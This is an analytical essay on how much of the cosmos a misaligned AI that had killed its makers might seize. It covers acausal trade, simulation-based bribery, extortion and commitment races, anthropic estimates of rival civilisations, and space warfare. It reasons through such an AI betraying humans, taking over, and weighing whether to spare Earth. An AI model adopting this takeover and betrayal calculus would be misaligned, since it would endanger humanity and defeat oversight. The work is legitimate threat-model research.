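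Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save brain-states and sell them to aliens, and he didn't confidently rule out a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. But he thinks that people who ask why an AI would kill them aren't wondering about alien zoos, and that most versions of the sale involve something most people would call death. The aliens might wait billions of years to run a scan, run many copies of it, or alter it first. He also thinks that people who consider such a sale more likely than not are too confident in a rather specific story.

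A related argument is that humans who had aligned their AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had just taken over, and reward the ones that spared their humans. A real AI that had just taken over would have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007, and defends it against Soares's essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*.

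Soares's essay is about agents who, unlike most people, can cooperate with a stranger because each understands how the other decides. He argues, against readers who expected such an AI to be generous to humans, that it would cooperate only when doing so got it more paperclips. That requires the other side's behaviour to depend on whether the AI will keep its word. Humans who release an AI without understanding its mind would have released a treacherous one too, so their decision gives it no reason to repay them. Soares compares them to a rock with "cooperate" written on it, which a sensible player would betray.

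An imaginary questioner in the essay objects that one star system is only about 10⁻²⁴ of what the AI could reach, so the AI would have to be almost impossibly sure that humans couldn't tell the difference. Soares thinks it could be that sure, because this takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses, and an AI that could scan the brains of the people who released it could easily get that much.

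In reply to the argument about simulations, he expects an AI to recognise the real world by its vastly greater computing power, and he sees no reason why simulators in general would reward kindness to humans instead of, say, building gold obelisks. Also, if the AI gave humans half its region in return for a promised 1% of the region, it would end up with 51%, when it could have had 100% by betraying them.

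That arithmetic counts much less against small gifts than against large ones. Suppose successful humans would give the AI a millionth of a region the size of its own, and sparing Earth means giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its region. The AI would gain by sparing Earth if it thought there was more than about a 0.05% chance of being in such a simulation. A reader similarly complained that the whole essay mostly refutes the hope of getting half the universe, when the serious claim is about getting between a millionth and a trillionth. This complaint seems right, and Soares's own concessions about asteroids support it.

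Greenblatt finds trade with aliens plausible enough that he expects an AI to keep people alive if doing so takes very few resources, but he thinks it would be "totally insane to depend on this". An AI at war with humans, or racing against another AI, might kill billions of people before it had time to consider trading with aliens. Keeping the survivors alive would also add almost nothing to the value of the region, because they would use only about a billionth of its resources. If Greenblatt is right that trade accounts for half the value of the AI's region, nearly all of that half must come from deals about how the AI uses the rest of its galaxies.

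### Threats and commitment races

The conditions that make trade possible also make threats possible. An AI that doesn't mind suffering could threaten to create a lot of it unless a kinder civilisation gave it what it wanted. The kinder civilisation would find it much harder to threaten back, because an AI that cares only about paperclips has no one it wants to protect. Distance protects a civilisation from fleets but not from these threats, because the AI can act on predictions of how the civilisation would respond.

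Suppose an AI and a neighbour have to divide 100 galaxies. If the AI irrevocably commits to fighting unless it gets 80, and the neighbour has committed to nothing, the neighbour does best to accept 20. Each side therefore wants to commit first, perhaps before it has thought the matter through, which is called a commitment race. If both commit to taking 80, they fight over galaxies they could have shared. Intelligence doesn't necessarily prevent such a fight. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a conflict always looks wasteful afterwards, but the strategy that led to it may still have been the best one given what each side knew when it chose.

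Greenblatt is fairly relaxed about this. Carrying out a threat wastes resources, and he thinks an agent can avoid the race with one simple commitment. It commits that, once it understands how it could reasonably have made commitments, it will act as though it had made them that way all along. He doesn't think this obviously works, but he expects it to work well enough in practice. Soares thinks capable agents will ignore threats because giving in to one invites more. If both are right, an AI would gain little from extortion and would seldom try it.

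Greenblatt doubts that agents extort more than 5% of usable resources from one another and guesses that trade adds about 10% to the value of our universe, though he is "wildly uncertain" about both figures. He treats the two percentages as directly comparable, so he worries less about who gets to extort than about who gets to trade. But he guesses that the worst use of a given amount of computing might be five times as bad as the best use is good. If so, threats carried out with 2% of the resources would cancel the 10% gain from trade. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that threats may be hard to prevent and could leave the future worse than nothing.

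Some people would rather keep AIs out of this kind of bargaining. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, advises developers to build early AIs that don't think about distant superintelligences at all. Otherwise an AI might imagine a paperclip maximiser, conclude that the maximiser will do something terrible unless obeyed, and secretly adopt its goal. In a comment there, Christiano called the related worry about simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". Critch also writes, in the summary of *Acausal normalcy*, that he thinks no powerful idea of this dangerous kind survives careful reasoning. An AI that never thought about aliens would be safe from their threats but would miss any acausal trades they offered.

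The person who replied to Greenblatt's estimates was more worried, because a misaligned AI would compete with better civilisations for influence over others. If some AIs elsewhere were easy to manipulate by acausal means, for example, a misaligned AI from Earth might get to them before a kinder civilisation did. The same person also argued that our universe is so small compared with everything that exists that an Earth-born civilisation may do most of its good or harm through its influence elsewhere. An aligned civilisation would probably have a good influence and a misaligned AI a bad one, and the difference could be far larger than any value that trade added to the AI's own region.

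Greenblatt answered that a civilisation that controls little can create little value directly, but it also has little to offer anyone else, so its influence should shrink in proportion. He agreed that influence could still matter more if distant civilisations care about our universe far more than its owner does, and he thinks it reasonably likely that most of the value at stake, good or bad, comes from acausal trade. He and his critic therefore disagree mainly about whether a misaligned AI's dealings with others would do more good than harm, and both rely mostly on intuition.

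## How many rivals there are and when they would be met

A misaligned AI can bargain with a neighbouring civilisation, or stop at its border, only if there is one. Nobody has observed a civilisation that began anywhere but Earth, so estimates of how many there are rest mostly on two facts. Humans appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang in a galaxy that seems untouched, and nothing astronomers have seen looks like the work of an expanding civilisation. People draw very different conclusions from these facts, partly because they disagree about how intelligent life evolves and about what anyone can infer from their own existence.

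### A deadline for new civilisations

The best-known estimate comes from Hanson and colleagues. Their model has three adjustable numbers: how often expanding civilisations arise, how fast they spread, and how steeply the chance of one arising grows with time.

The steepness comes from an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Carter supposed that evolution has to get through several "hard steps" to produce intelligent life, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one. If there is only one hard step, doubling the time a planet stays habitable doubles its chance of producing intelligent life. With n hard steps, the chance grows as the nth power of the time available, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2⁶, or 64. Cancer works in much the same way. A cell typically needs six or seven rare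 mutations to become cancerous, and the expected wait for each is much longer than a lifetime, but about 40% of people get cancer because the mutations could occur in any of the body's roughly 3 × 10¹³ cells.

On the few planets that complete all the hard steps, the steps are evenly spaced on average, however difficult each one is, and the habitable time left at the end is about as long as one of the gaps. With n hard steps, each gap is therefore about 1/(n + 1) of the habitable period. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, so n would be about 3.9. But life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, and a gap of that length would make n about 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible. The range is wide because the estimate relies on two measurements from one planet.

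If the chance of success grows so steeply, humans seem to have arrived much earlier than expected. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some around 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for 100 times as long as Earth would have 10¹² times Earth's chance of producing a civilisation, so nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future, around small, dim stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that humans would be among the first 1% to arrive if some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humans would be in roughly the first 10%, assuming six hard steps.

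Like Soares, they explain this by a deadline. Anyone who evolves in an empty galaxy must do so before expanding civilisations take all the space.

Hanson and colleagues also use the deadline to estimate how often expanders arise. They treat today as a typical date for an expanding civilisation to begin. If expanders were much more common, they would have filled the universe before now, and if they were much rarer, a typical one would begin later. The estimate doesn't require humans to become expanders. They compare it to standing on a strange planet and judging that you could jump 1.3 metres, which is evidence about the planet's gravity even if you never jump.

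Hanson and colleagues estimate how fast expanders travel from the fact that we see none. In their model, expanders already hold a third to a half of all space when a typical new one begins, and a visible one would usually look much bigger than the full Moon. We may see none because they travel almost as fast as their own light. For any moment in the past, there is a region from which light leaving then could have reached Earth by now. An expander that began at that moment in the inner part of the region would already be here. The inner part makes up v³ of the region's volume, where v is the expansion speed as a share of light speed. At half light speed that is an eighth, which leaves seven eighths of the region where an expander would be visible but not yet here. At 90% of light speed, only 27% is left. They therefore find speeds below about a third of light speed very unlikely and conclude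 that expanders probably travel at more than half.

From these three numbers, they estimate that expanders already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They also estimate that descendants of humanity could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. The timing depends on the steepness. With a power of six and expansion at half light speed, the middle half of their simulated civilisations first meet a neighbour after 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. With a power of twelve and expansion at three quarters of light speed, the range is 0.2 to 0.9 billion years, because steeper growth makes civilisations start closer together in both time and space.

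### How far away the neighbours would be

Suppose one expanding civilisation arises for every million galaxies. Ord's affectable universe has about 20 billion galaxies in a volume of 18,800 cubic billion light years, or slightly more than a million galaxies in each cubic billion light years. Each civilisation's share of space is then about 0.94 cubic billion light years, and a sphere of that volume has a radius of

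(3 × 0.94 / 4π)^(1/3) ≈ 0.61 billion light years

A misaligned AI from Earth would reach the borders of rival civilisations roughly 600 million light years away. If they set out when it did, it would get there in about 600 million years at close to light speed, or 1.2 billion years at half that speed. It would hold a million galaxies, which is about 14 times as many as in the sphere Soares uses and 1/20,000 of the affectable universe.

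This distance depends on what counts as a galaxy. Hanson and colleagues include very small ones, which gives about two million galaxies in a cube a billion light years on each side, and a radius of 490 million light years. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses a count about seven times lower, which gives a radius of 940 million light years. By Hanson and colleagues' count, the Milky Way has as many stars as 1,000 average galaxies, so "one in a million galaxies" means about one for every thousand galaxies like ours.

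Other models put the neighbours farther away. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson, 2015) works through 81 scenarios, which combine nine expansion speeds, three histories of how life appears and three assumptions about how late humans have arrived. A typical result was one new expander per 1,000 cubic billion light years every billion years. If that rate held for ten billion years, each expander would have about 100 cubic billion light years, the volume of a sphere with a radius of 2.9 billion light years. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, likewise puts civilisations of this kind at distances of around a billion light years.

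Olson's expanders are so much rarer because his model has no steep power law. He assumes that a civilisation appears between 4.5 and 6 billion years after its planet forms, or never. If no civilisation expanded, the average one in his baseline history would arrive 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang. That is only about a billion years after humans did, so humans are not unusually early in his model and their timing needs no special explanation.

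When expanders' starts are spread over billions of years, the first ones have plenty of time to take everything. Kipping's model gives every galaxy the same small, constant chance of producing an expander from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang onwards. If expanders spread at a tenth of light speed, half of the universe is full today if one galaxy in a million has ever produced one. At close to light speed, one in a billion is enough. Raising the rate at which galaxies produce expanders tenfold takes the filled share from 50% to 99.9%.

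Fast expanders can be as common as one per million galaxies only if nearly all of them start around now or later. The power law makes this possible, so the estimate of nearby rivals relies heavily on the hard steps being real.

### The chance that nobody is there

These models mostly describe what expanders would be like if there are any. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, asked whether there are any other civilisations. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of places where intelligent life could arise and the lack of any sign of it. People often frame it with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins, to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way.

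Sandberg and colleagues argue that the conflict comes from using a single best guess for each factor. In their example, there are nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the best guesses of 0.1 gives one civilisation per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. On those numbers, the chance of an empty galaxy is around 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make life extremely rare.

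Nobody knows how life began, so Sandberg and colleagues think the rate at which it begins is uncertain by 200 orders of magnitude or more. When they put ranges like this into the Drake equation, they get a mean of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy but a median of 0.32. They also get a 52% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

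They then adjust the 38% for the lack of any sign of other civilisations. Finding no signals from 1,000 stars raises it only to 39%. A survey of 100,000 galaxies found none where a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, which raises it to 54%, given their guesses about whether such civilisations are possible and how often one succeeds. The strongest evidence is that nobody seems to have settled our part of the galaxy, which raises it to 85%. This figure assumes that civilisations can spread between stars and that we would notice if they had.

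The affectable universe is much smaller, but this barely changes the odds because the uncertainty covers so many orders of magnitude. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, there is a good chance that no rival civilisation would ever stop a misaligned AI, which could then take all 20 billion galaxies.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Whether to believe in the crowded universe or the empty one depends largely on a dispute about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers of your kind who actually exist, which favours theories in which someone like you is typical. Under the self-indication assumption, the draw is instead from all the observers who *might* exist, and this favours theories in which many people are in your situation.

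Suppose two theories about a large region of space agree that ten civilisations have appeared by now. In the first, another 990 appear later, while in the second, expanders fill the region and no others ever appear. Under self-sampling, the chance of being among the first ten is 1% on the first theory and 100% on the second, so our early arrival favours the second theory by 100 to 1. Under self-indication, it favours neither, because both theories have ten civilisations in our position. Our earliness is therefore puzzling only to people who reason by something like self-sampling, as Hanson and colleagues implicitly do.

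Self-indication also favours theories with rivals. If one theory has a single civilisation like ours in the region today and another has 1,000, self-indication favours the second by 1,000 to 1. Self-sampling favours neither, as long as we are equally typical in both. Self-indication therefore leaves little probability on theories in which life is extraordinarily rare, which account for most of the chance that we are alone. But expanders can't be too common, or they would have left no empty space for us to appear in.

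Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, worked out where the balance lies. In his model, the share of space that expanders haven't reached by today is

e^(−αv³s)

Here α is the rate at which expanders arise, v is their speed as a share of light speed, and s is a number that depends on the expansion of the universe and on when habitable planets formed. Olson starts by treating every order of magnitude for α as equally likely. He then applies self-indication, which multiplies the weight of each α by the number of civilisations like ours, a number proportional to α times the empty share. The empty share is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so on average the universe is half full. The chance that at least one expander is visible from Earth is 1 − v³, which is 87.5% at half light speed and 27% at 90%. The average α at half light speed is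 about 40 times what Olson's earlier baseline model gave when he assumed that humans had arrived at the average time.

Kipping gets a similar answer from his simpler model, in which self-indication gives the most weight to a universe 63% full. He thinks self-sampling gives little guidance if our only evidence is that we exist somewhere empty, because everyone who looks for aliens in an empty region will find none, however common such regions are.

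Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk applied both rules to one large model. Under self-indication, many expanders will almost certainly appear in the region we could affect, whereas under self-sampling there is about an 85% chance that none will. The self-sampling result reverses if planets around long-lived stars can definitely support advanced life, because humans would then be early, and a deadline would be the natural explanation for that. So under self-sampling, the expected number of rivals depends heavily on whether planets around red dwarfs are habitable, which astronomers may eventually find out.

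The simulated world that best fits our situation, according to Cook, has five hard steps and about 7,000 expanders in a volume the size of the observable universe. They travel at 80% of light speed and already hold 22% of space. The median wait until one becomes visible from Earth is 1.5 billion years, and the chance of seeing one in the next century is about one in 20 million. Another of his simulated worlds matters most to someone who cares about total value and weighs each possibility by how much Earth could affect. It has only 150 expanders in the same volume, and an expander from Earth would get 31% of the region within its reach.

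Finnveden's figures for Earth's share, 0.5% at the median and 5% on average, fall between these two.

The table converts several of these estimates into the average space for each expander:

| Estimate | Cubic billion light years per expander | Radius of a sphere that size | Share of the affectable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues | 0.05 to 15 | 230 million to 1.5 billion light years | 0.0003% to 0.08% |
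| One per million galaxies | 0.94 | 610 million light years | 0.005% |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, best-fitting world | 60 | 2.4 billion light years | 0.3% |
| Olson, typical rate | 100 | 2.9 billion light years | 0.5% |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, world with most at stake | 2,800 | 8.7 billion light years | 15% |
| Nobody else | none | 16.5 billion light years | 100% |

The amount a misaligned AI could take differs by a factor of several hundred thousand between the top and bottom of the table. Part of that difference comes from biology, but much of it comes from the choice between two rules for anthropic reasoning (inference from one's own existence), which no telescope can test directly. Kipping notes that nobody has a definitive theory of such reasoning. It seems wise to take both the crowded and the empty universe seriously, especially because far more galaxies are at stake in the empty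 one.

Self-indication predicts that the practical limit on expansion speed is probably low, which engineers could check. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, show that self-indication divides the prior probability of each expansion speed by the speed cubed, because slow expanders leave more room for civilisations like ours. Someone who starts out thinking that 10% and 90% of light speed are equally likely to be the limit should end up favouring 10% by 729 to 1. If people built self-replicating probes that could travel at 90% of light speed, that would count heavily against either self-indication or the picture of expanding civilisations.

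This is in tension with Hanson and colleagues, who infer high expansion speeds from the fact that we see no other civilisations. Olson and Ord agree that a thorough survey that found nobody would raise the estimated speed again. But astronomers have searched only a tiny fraction of the galaxies such a survey would need to cover, so how much the estimate should rise now depends on whether an expander's territory would be obvious without a special search.

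### Doubts about the hard steps

In 2021, Hanson and colleagues said they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred. Mills and colleagues have since published one in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), where they use evidence of how life and the Earth's surface changed together to challenge the model's main assumptions. They propose that the evolution of humans, or of something like them, was more predictable than Carter thought. They present this as an alternative that scientists can test, and don't claim to have disproved the hard steps.

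If they are right, the earliness puzzle would be weaker but wouldn't quite disappear, since most habitable time may still lie in the future around small stars, and some calculations without hard steps also find humans somewhat early. But the case for neighbours within a few hundred million light years would lose its main support. Doubts about hard steps are therefore a reason to expect fast expanders to be farther away, but not to think that we are alone, because the universe can still fill up in Kipping's model, which has no hard steps.

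If evolution is easier, there could also be many more civilisations at our stage. In that case, hardly any of them could have expanded, because the galaxy still looks empty.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) raises a different worry. If expanders have filled most regions but not ours, our surroundings are unusual, which fits poorly with the usual assumption in cosmology that large regions are much alike. But people can evolve only in the empty regions, so it is less surprising that we find ourselves in one. The paper adds that the idea could in principle be tested by searching distant galaxies instead of nearby stars.

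### Expansion that nobody would notice

All of these estimates use the empty sky as evidence, which is much weaker if expanders are hard to see. Armstrong and Sandberg's "police probes" could guard a galaxy against other builders without changing its appearance. The philosopher Magnus Vinding has also raised the possibility of quiet expansionists, which spread widely but leave few visible traces.

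In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that we should expect a civilisation to expand quietly once AI runs its space industry. He imagines launching one ten-kilogram probe a year for 10,000 years, one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. At 1% of light speed, each probe needs 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which a square kilometre of solar panels near Earth's orbit could collect in less than a day if they wasted nothing. Probes that built a few successors at each stop could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. They would watch, keep archives and guard against disaster at home, so they would not need to enclose stars.

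Ivliev still thinks the silence is informative, because a single old civilisation of this kind should have left something in or near the solar system. Nobody has found anything, so he concludes that there probably hasn't been one within range. That conclusion seems premature. Astronomers would notice a nearby galaxy missing most of its starlight, but nobody has searched the solar system closely enough to rule out a dormant ten-kilogram machine.

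Sandberg and colleagues calculated that seeing no settlement raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38% to 85%. These figures imply that the prior chance of seeing none was about 45%. If there is an even chance that settlement would be invisible to us, that prior chance rises to about 72%, and the chance that we are alone falls from 85% to 0.38/0.72, or 53%.

How well the expanders are hidden matters for the misaligned AI, because hidden rivals could be closer than Hanson and colleagues estimate. They consider a case in which the expanders' territory looks only subtly different from outside, but we would still notice if we were inside it. Most of their model would still hold, and they would lose only the evidence that civilisations expand at high speed. Halving that speed halves the average distance between civilisations. Astronomers might find the expanders by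 looking for faint circular borders in the sky.

If we wouldn't notice a rival civilisation even from inside its territory, the reasoning fails, because it starts from the belief that nobody has taken our galaxy. An AI leaving Earth might then meet a rival within a few light years. The AI would have very little to take, but a good human future would have been just as confined. There is no evidence that such a hidden rival exists, and it would have had to leave Earth alone for a very long time.

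### What the silence says about AI

If misaligned AIs often arose in our part of the universe and then expanded, we probably wouldn't exist, because one of them should have got here by now. If we did exist, we would see its territory approaching. We do exist and see no such territory, which is good evidence that expanding AIs have been rare nearby, unless they are very well hidden. By Kipping's figures, if they travel at close to light speed and more than about one galaxy in a billion had produced one, they would have filled at least half of the universe.

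The lack of any sign of alien civilisations limits how many expanders there can be, but it gives no information about how many of them are misaligned. It therefore isn't evidence that AI usually turns out well. An aligned civilisation that expanded would take the galaxies too. If 100 expanders had started close enough to reach us, we would be unlikely to be here, whether one or 99 of them were AIs that had killed their makers.

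We also can't tell from an empty sky whether civilisations are rare or just rarely expand. Perhaps one galaxy in a billion produces a species like ours, and every such species fills the surrounding space, often with a misaligned AI. Or perhaps every galaxy produces one, and only one in a billion of these species ever expands. The sky would look much the same in both cases, but humanity's prospects would be very different. Even if expanding AIs had overrun most of the universe, the last few civilisations would still see an empty sky and a long record of nothing happening, because they would live in the places the AIs hadn't reached.

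Some people have instead used AI to explain why we see no alien civilisations. The "great filter" is Hanson's name for whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter will develop into an expanding civilisation. According to Ivliev's summary, Michael Garrett proposes that rapid AI development may be such a filter, destroying civilisations before they are securely established on several planets.

If an AI destroys its makers but then spreads, it is still an expander, and we would still have to explain why none has arrived. AI can explain the silence only if it destroys its makers and then stops, perhaps because it breaks down or has no use for other stars. This would also have to happen almost every time. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a disaster that destroyed 99% of civilisations would do little to explain the silence. If every galaxy had produced just one civilisation like ours,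 all but about one in a billion would have to fail to expand, or fast expanders would already have filled more than half of the universe.

In Sergey Popov's gentler version, also summarised by Ivliev, civilisations hand their big decisions to AIs, which see no rational reason to spread across the galaxy. This again has to hold nearly everywhere, and Ivliev rejects it because an AI could want a few distant outposts as insurance.

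Whether the silence should make us more pessimistic about the future depends on which of the two rules we use. Without self-indication, it is natural to respond to an empty sky by revising whichever belief was most uncertain, which is the one about how life begins. Sandberg and colleagues find that the evidence lowers the median share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers the median lifetime of a detectable civilisation by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us and that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

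Self-indication blocks that escape, because it favours theories in which civilisations like ours are common. If they are common, something must stop most of them from expanding. If q is the chance that a civilisation like ours goes on to expand, Olson and Ord show that self-indication divides the prior probability of each value of q by q. Someone who thought q was equally likely to be 50% or 1% would end up favouring 1% by 50 to 1, and their average estimate would fall from about 25% to about 2%. In Cook's best-fitting world, q is about 2.5%.

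Hanson and colleagues get a related result without assuming self-indication. If at least one in 10,000 civilisations like ours goes on to expand, there has probably never been another in the Milky Way. Finding one would therefore suggest that humanity is unlikely to leave the galaxy, either because it can't or because it chooses not to.

A low q would be bad news for humanity's long-term future. It could result from anything that keeps a civilisation at home, including pandemics, nuclear war, a decision not to expand, and an AI that kills its makers and then breaks down, so it isn't specifically a warning about misaligned AI. An AI that kills its makers and spreads counts towards q, so a low q makes that outcome less likely too. Olson and Ord add that if humanity develops the technology to expand, this will be evidence that q is higher than self-indication suggested. That evidence would be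 the same whether humans or a misaligned AI controlled the probes.

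## Whether a border could be defended

If an AI from Earth meets a rival, the border will stay where they met only if taking a galaxy would use more resources than the attacker would gain from it. There are no known conflicts of this kind, so the evidence consists of known physics and guesses about what very advanced engineers could do with it.

The most detailed analysis is a blog essay by Millidge (2025), *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. Millidge, who warns that he isn't a physicist, imagines a war between two about equally strong civilisations, one holding the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. He assumes that each can use the energy of all its stars and has nothing left to invent, and that nothing travels faster than light. He concludes that such a war is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than taking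 it. Wiblin drew on this essay for his case that borders would last.

### Lasers

The attacker's fastest weapon is light, which it could fire from huge arrays of lasers built around its stars, all pointed at one target in the other galaxy. The space between galaxies is so empty that the beam would lose almost nothing on the way. The defender would get no warning, because the first light to arrive would be the attack.

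Millidge gives the combined beam a power of 10³⁵ watts and says it would vaporise Earth in 10 microseconds. Blowing Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the beam would actually need about 2 milliseconds. Wiblin repeats the mistake with "a few microseconds". Microseconds would be right for an attacker that used all of its galaxy's starlight, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts on Ord's figures.

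The arrays would also have to be much bigger than Millidge says. Even a perfect beam spreads out as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is

r = 1.22 λL / D

Here λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the array. To hit a spot 300 kilometres in radius with green light, the array would have to be about 50 million kilometres wide, a third of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge suggests thousands of kilometres, which is far too small. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, notes the error, but its own figure is at least several hundred times too large. The correction makes little difference to anyone living on a planet. An array 5,000 kilometres wide would make a spot 2.9 million kilometres in radius, and Earth would catch only about five millionths of the beam, but that would still be enough to destroy the planet in about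 eight minutes.

The age of the attacker's information protects the defender. Astronomers in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to get here, so they have to aim at where a target will be five million years after the moment they see. They can do that for stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable. But a habitat that had changed its speed by one kilometre per second could be 17 light years from where they expected it, ignoring the galaxy's gravity. A disc of that radius has room for about 3 × 10²³ of the 300-kilometre spots, and a beam that hit 1,000 spots a second would need about nine trillion years to cover it. If the attacker spread the beam over the whole disc instead, the habitat would receive 1.3 watts per square metre, about a thousandth as strong as sunlight on Earth.

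Millidge therefore expects a careful defender to move away from its stars. It would pull the hydrogen out of them, share it among billions of habitats with their own fusion reactors, and have each habitat change its orbit at random every few thousand years. Anything that had to stay in a fixed place would be expendable. He also suggests hiding important equipment behind a black hole. The critique objects that a black hole focuses light behind it. This seems right, so the space behind one could be a bad place to hide.

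### Projectiles and fleets

An attacker needs a weapon that can steer to hit something that moves unpredictably. Millidge considers projectiles ranging in size from a dust grain to a moon, which would be launched at 90% or 99% of light speed and do their damage by collision alone. Near the end of the journey, they could scan for targets and correct their course.

The projectiles would arrive after their own light, which gives the defender some warning. The warning time in years is the distance in light years at which the defender first sees the projectile, multiplied by (c/v − 1), where v is the projectile's speed and c is the speed of light.

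| Distance when the defender first sees it | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years (at launch) | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 100,000 light years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 light years | 110 years | 10 years |
| 1 light year | 41 days | 4 days |
| 1 light hour | 7 minutes | 36 seconds |

Millidge and Wiblin both give a warning time of 250,000 years for the slower launch, which is slightly too low. This error matters less than how quickly the warning time shrinks at higher speeds. Launching at 99% of light speed instead of 90% takes almost five times as much energy per kilogram but cuts the warning time to about a tenth.

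The defender can make the projectile miss without destroying it. Space is so empty that a small sideways push is enough, provided the defender also stops the projectile from steering back. A laser could do both by burning off part of the surface, which pushes the projectile and blinds its sensors. Accelerating a million-tonne projectile to 90% of light speed takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules. The critique of Millidge's essay objects that deflecting it would also take a lot of energy, but its estimate is about 10²⁰ joules, roughly a millionth as much. That estimate gives the defender 4,000 seconds to act on a projectile one light hour away, which is too long, because the defender would see it there only 400 seconds before it arrived. The defender would have to push about 20 times as hard, but the launch would still take tens of thousands of times as much energy as the deflection.

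The attacker could make this harder by sending trillions of projectiles, keeping them cold and dark, and having each one split into a swarm just before it arrived. The defender could respond by placing telescopes and sensors far outside its galaxy, along with clouds of dust that would damage the projectiles and make them glow. Millidge thinks this contest probably favours the defender but isn't certain. If the defender saw the projectiles only at the last minute, it would lose most of its advantage.

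Invasion fleets look weakest, because they have to slow down. Wiblin says the equipment for slowing down would roughly double the load, but a rocket would need far more. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket weighs about a million times as much as the payload it has to stop. The engines would also point at the defender and burn for thousands of years, so the defender would see the fleet coming. A magnetic sail could slow the ships by dragging on the thin gas between galaxies, but its glow would also reveal them. Any survivors would have to build an industry from nothing in a galaxy where the enemy already owned everything.

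Millidge's attacker would therefore bombard the defender before invading. It would time its lasers and projectiles to arrive together, and it would keep firing without knowing the results, since it would have to wait five million years after the first shot to see its effect. After perhaps millions of years of bombardment, small self-replicating probes might find damaged regions where they could multiply unnoticed and then attack from much closer range. The defender would have to keep its sensors working well enough under fire to find these probes early.

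### Why even a paperclip maximiser would stay at home

An attacker that only wants resources benefits from a war if it gains more than it uses up. Suppose it has to spend k joules for every joule the defender spends on defence. The defender can then make conquest unprofitable by spending slightly more than 1/k of its galaxy's energy. If k is 100, the defender needs to spend about 1%, because overcoming those defences would use up a galaxy's worth of energy to win one damaged galaxy. If k is 2, the defender needs to spend about half.

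The calculation applies to attackers of any size. According to the critique, Millidge's conclusion is circular because he assumes two equal sides, and real rivals would rarely be equal. But even if a paperclip maximiser with 1,000 galaxies could win a war for one more, it would have no reason to start the war if it used more than a galaxy's worth of energy, because it would end up with fewer paperclips. Inequality is a bigger problem if the stronger side also has better technology, because k could then be much lower.

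Millidge concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will usually keep it. He expects short wars only where two powers reach a galaxy at about the same time, which should be rare. If a newcomer needs a million years to establish itself, and both powers travel at close to light speed, the contested galaxies on the AI's side lie within half a million light years of the border. That is about 0.6% of a region 250 million light years in radius. Millidge also used the distance to Andromeda, which favours the attacker. On Ord's figures, galaxies are on average about ten million light years apart, four times that distance.

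Greenblatt thinks it is about 80% likely that space war is defence-dominant, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can hold them easily. His reason is much the same as Millidge's, that things in space are far away and take a long time to reach.

If Millidge is right, neither side could take territory across the border. He concludes that early civilisations should settle as much as they can, since latecomers will find it hard to claim anything.

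The other 20% isn't clearly worse for the rest of the universe. Suppose 290,000 equally strong powers, one for each region of the size Soares describes, fought until one owned everything. An AI from Earth would have a 1 in 290,000 chance of winning, so on average it would end up with as much space as it started with, minus whatever the war destroyed. Its expected share would grow only if misaligned AIs were better at war than other powers. That's possible, since an AI with no population to protect might accept losses that others wouldn't, but nobody has studied the question.

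### Where the defender's advantage shrinks

The defender Millidge describes is mature and has spread out. A young civilisation that lives on a few planets, or has just enclosed its star in solar collectors, could lose everything in the first strike, because an enemy can predict where it all is.

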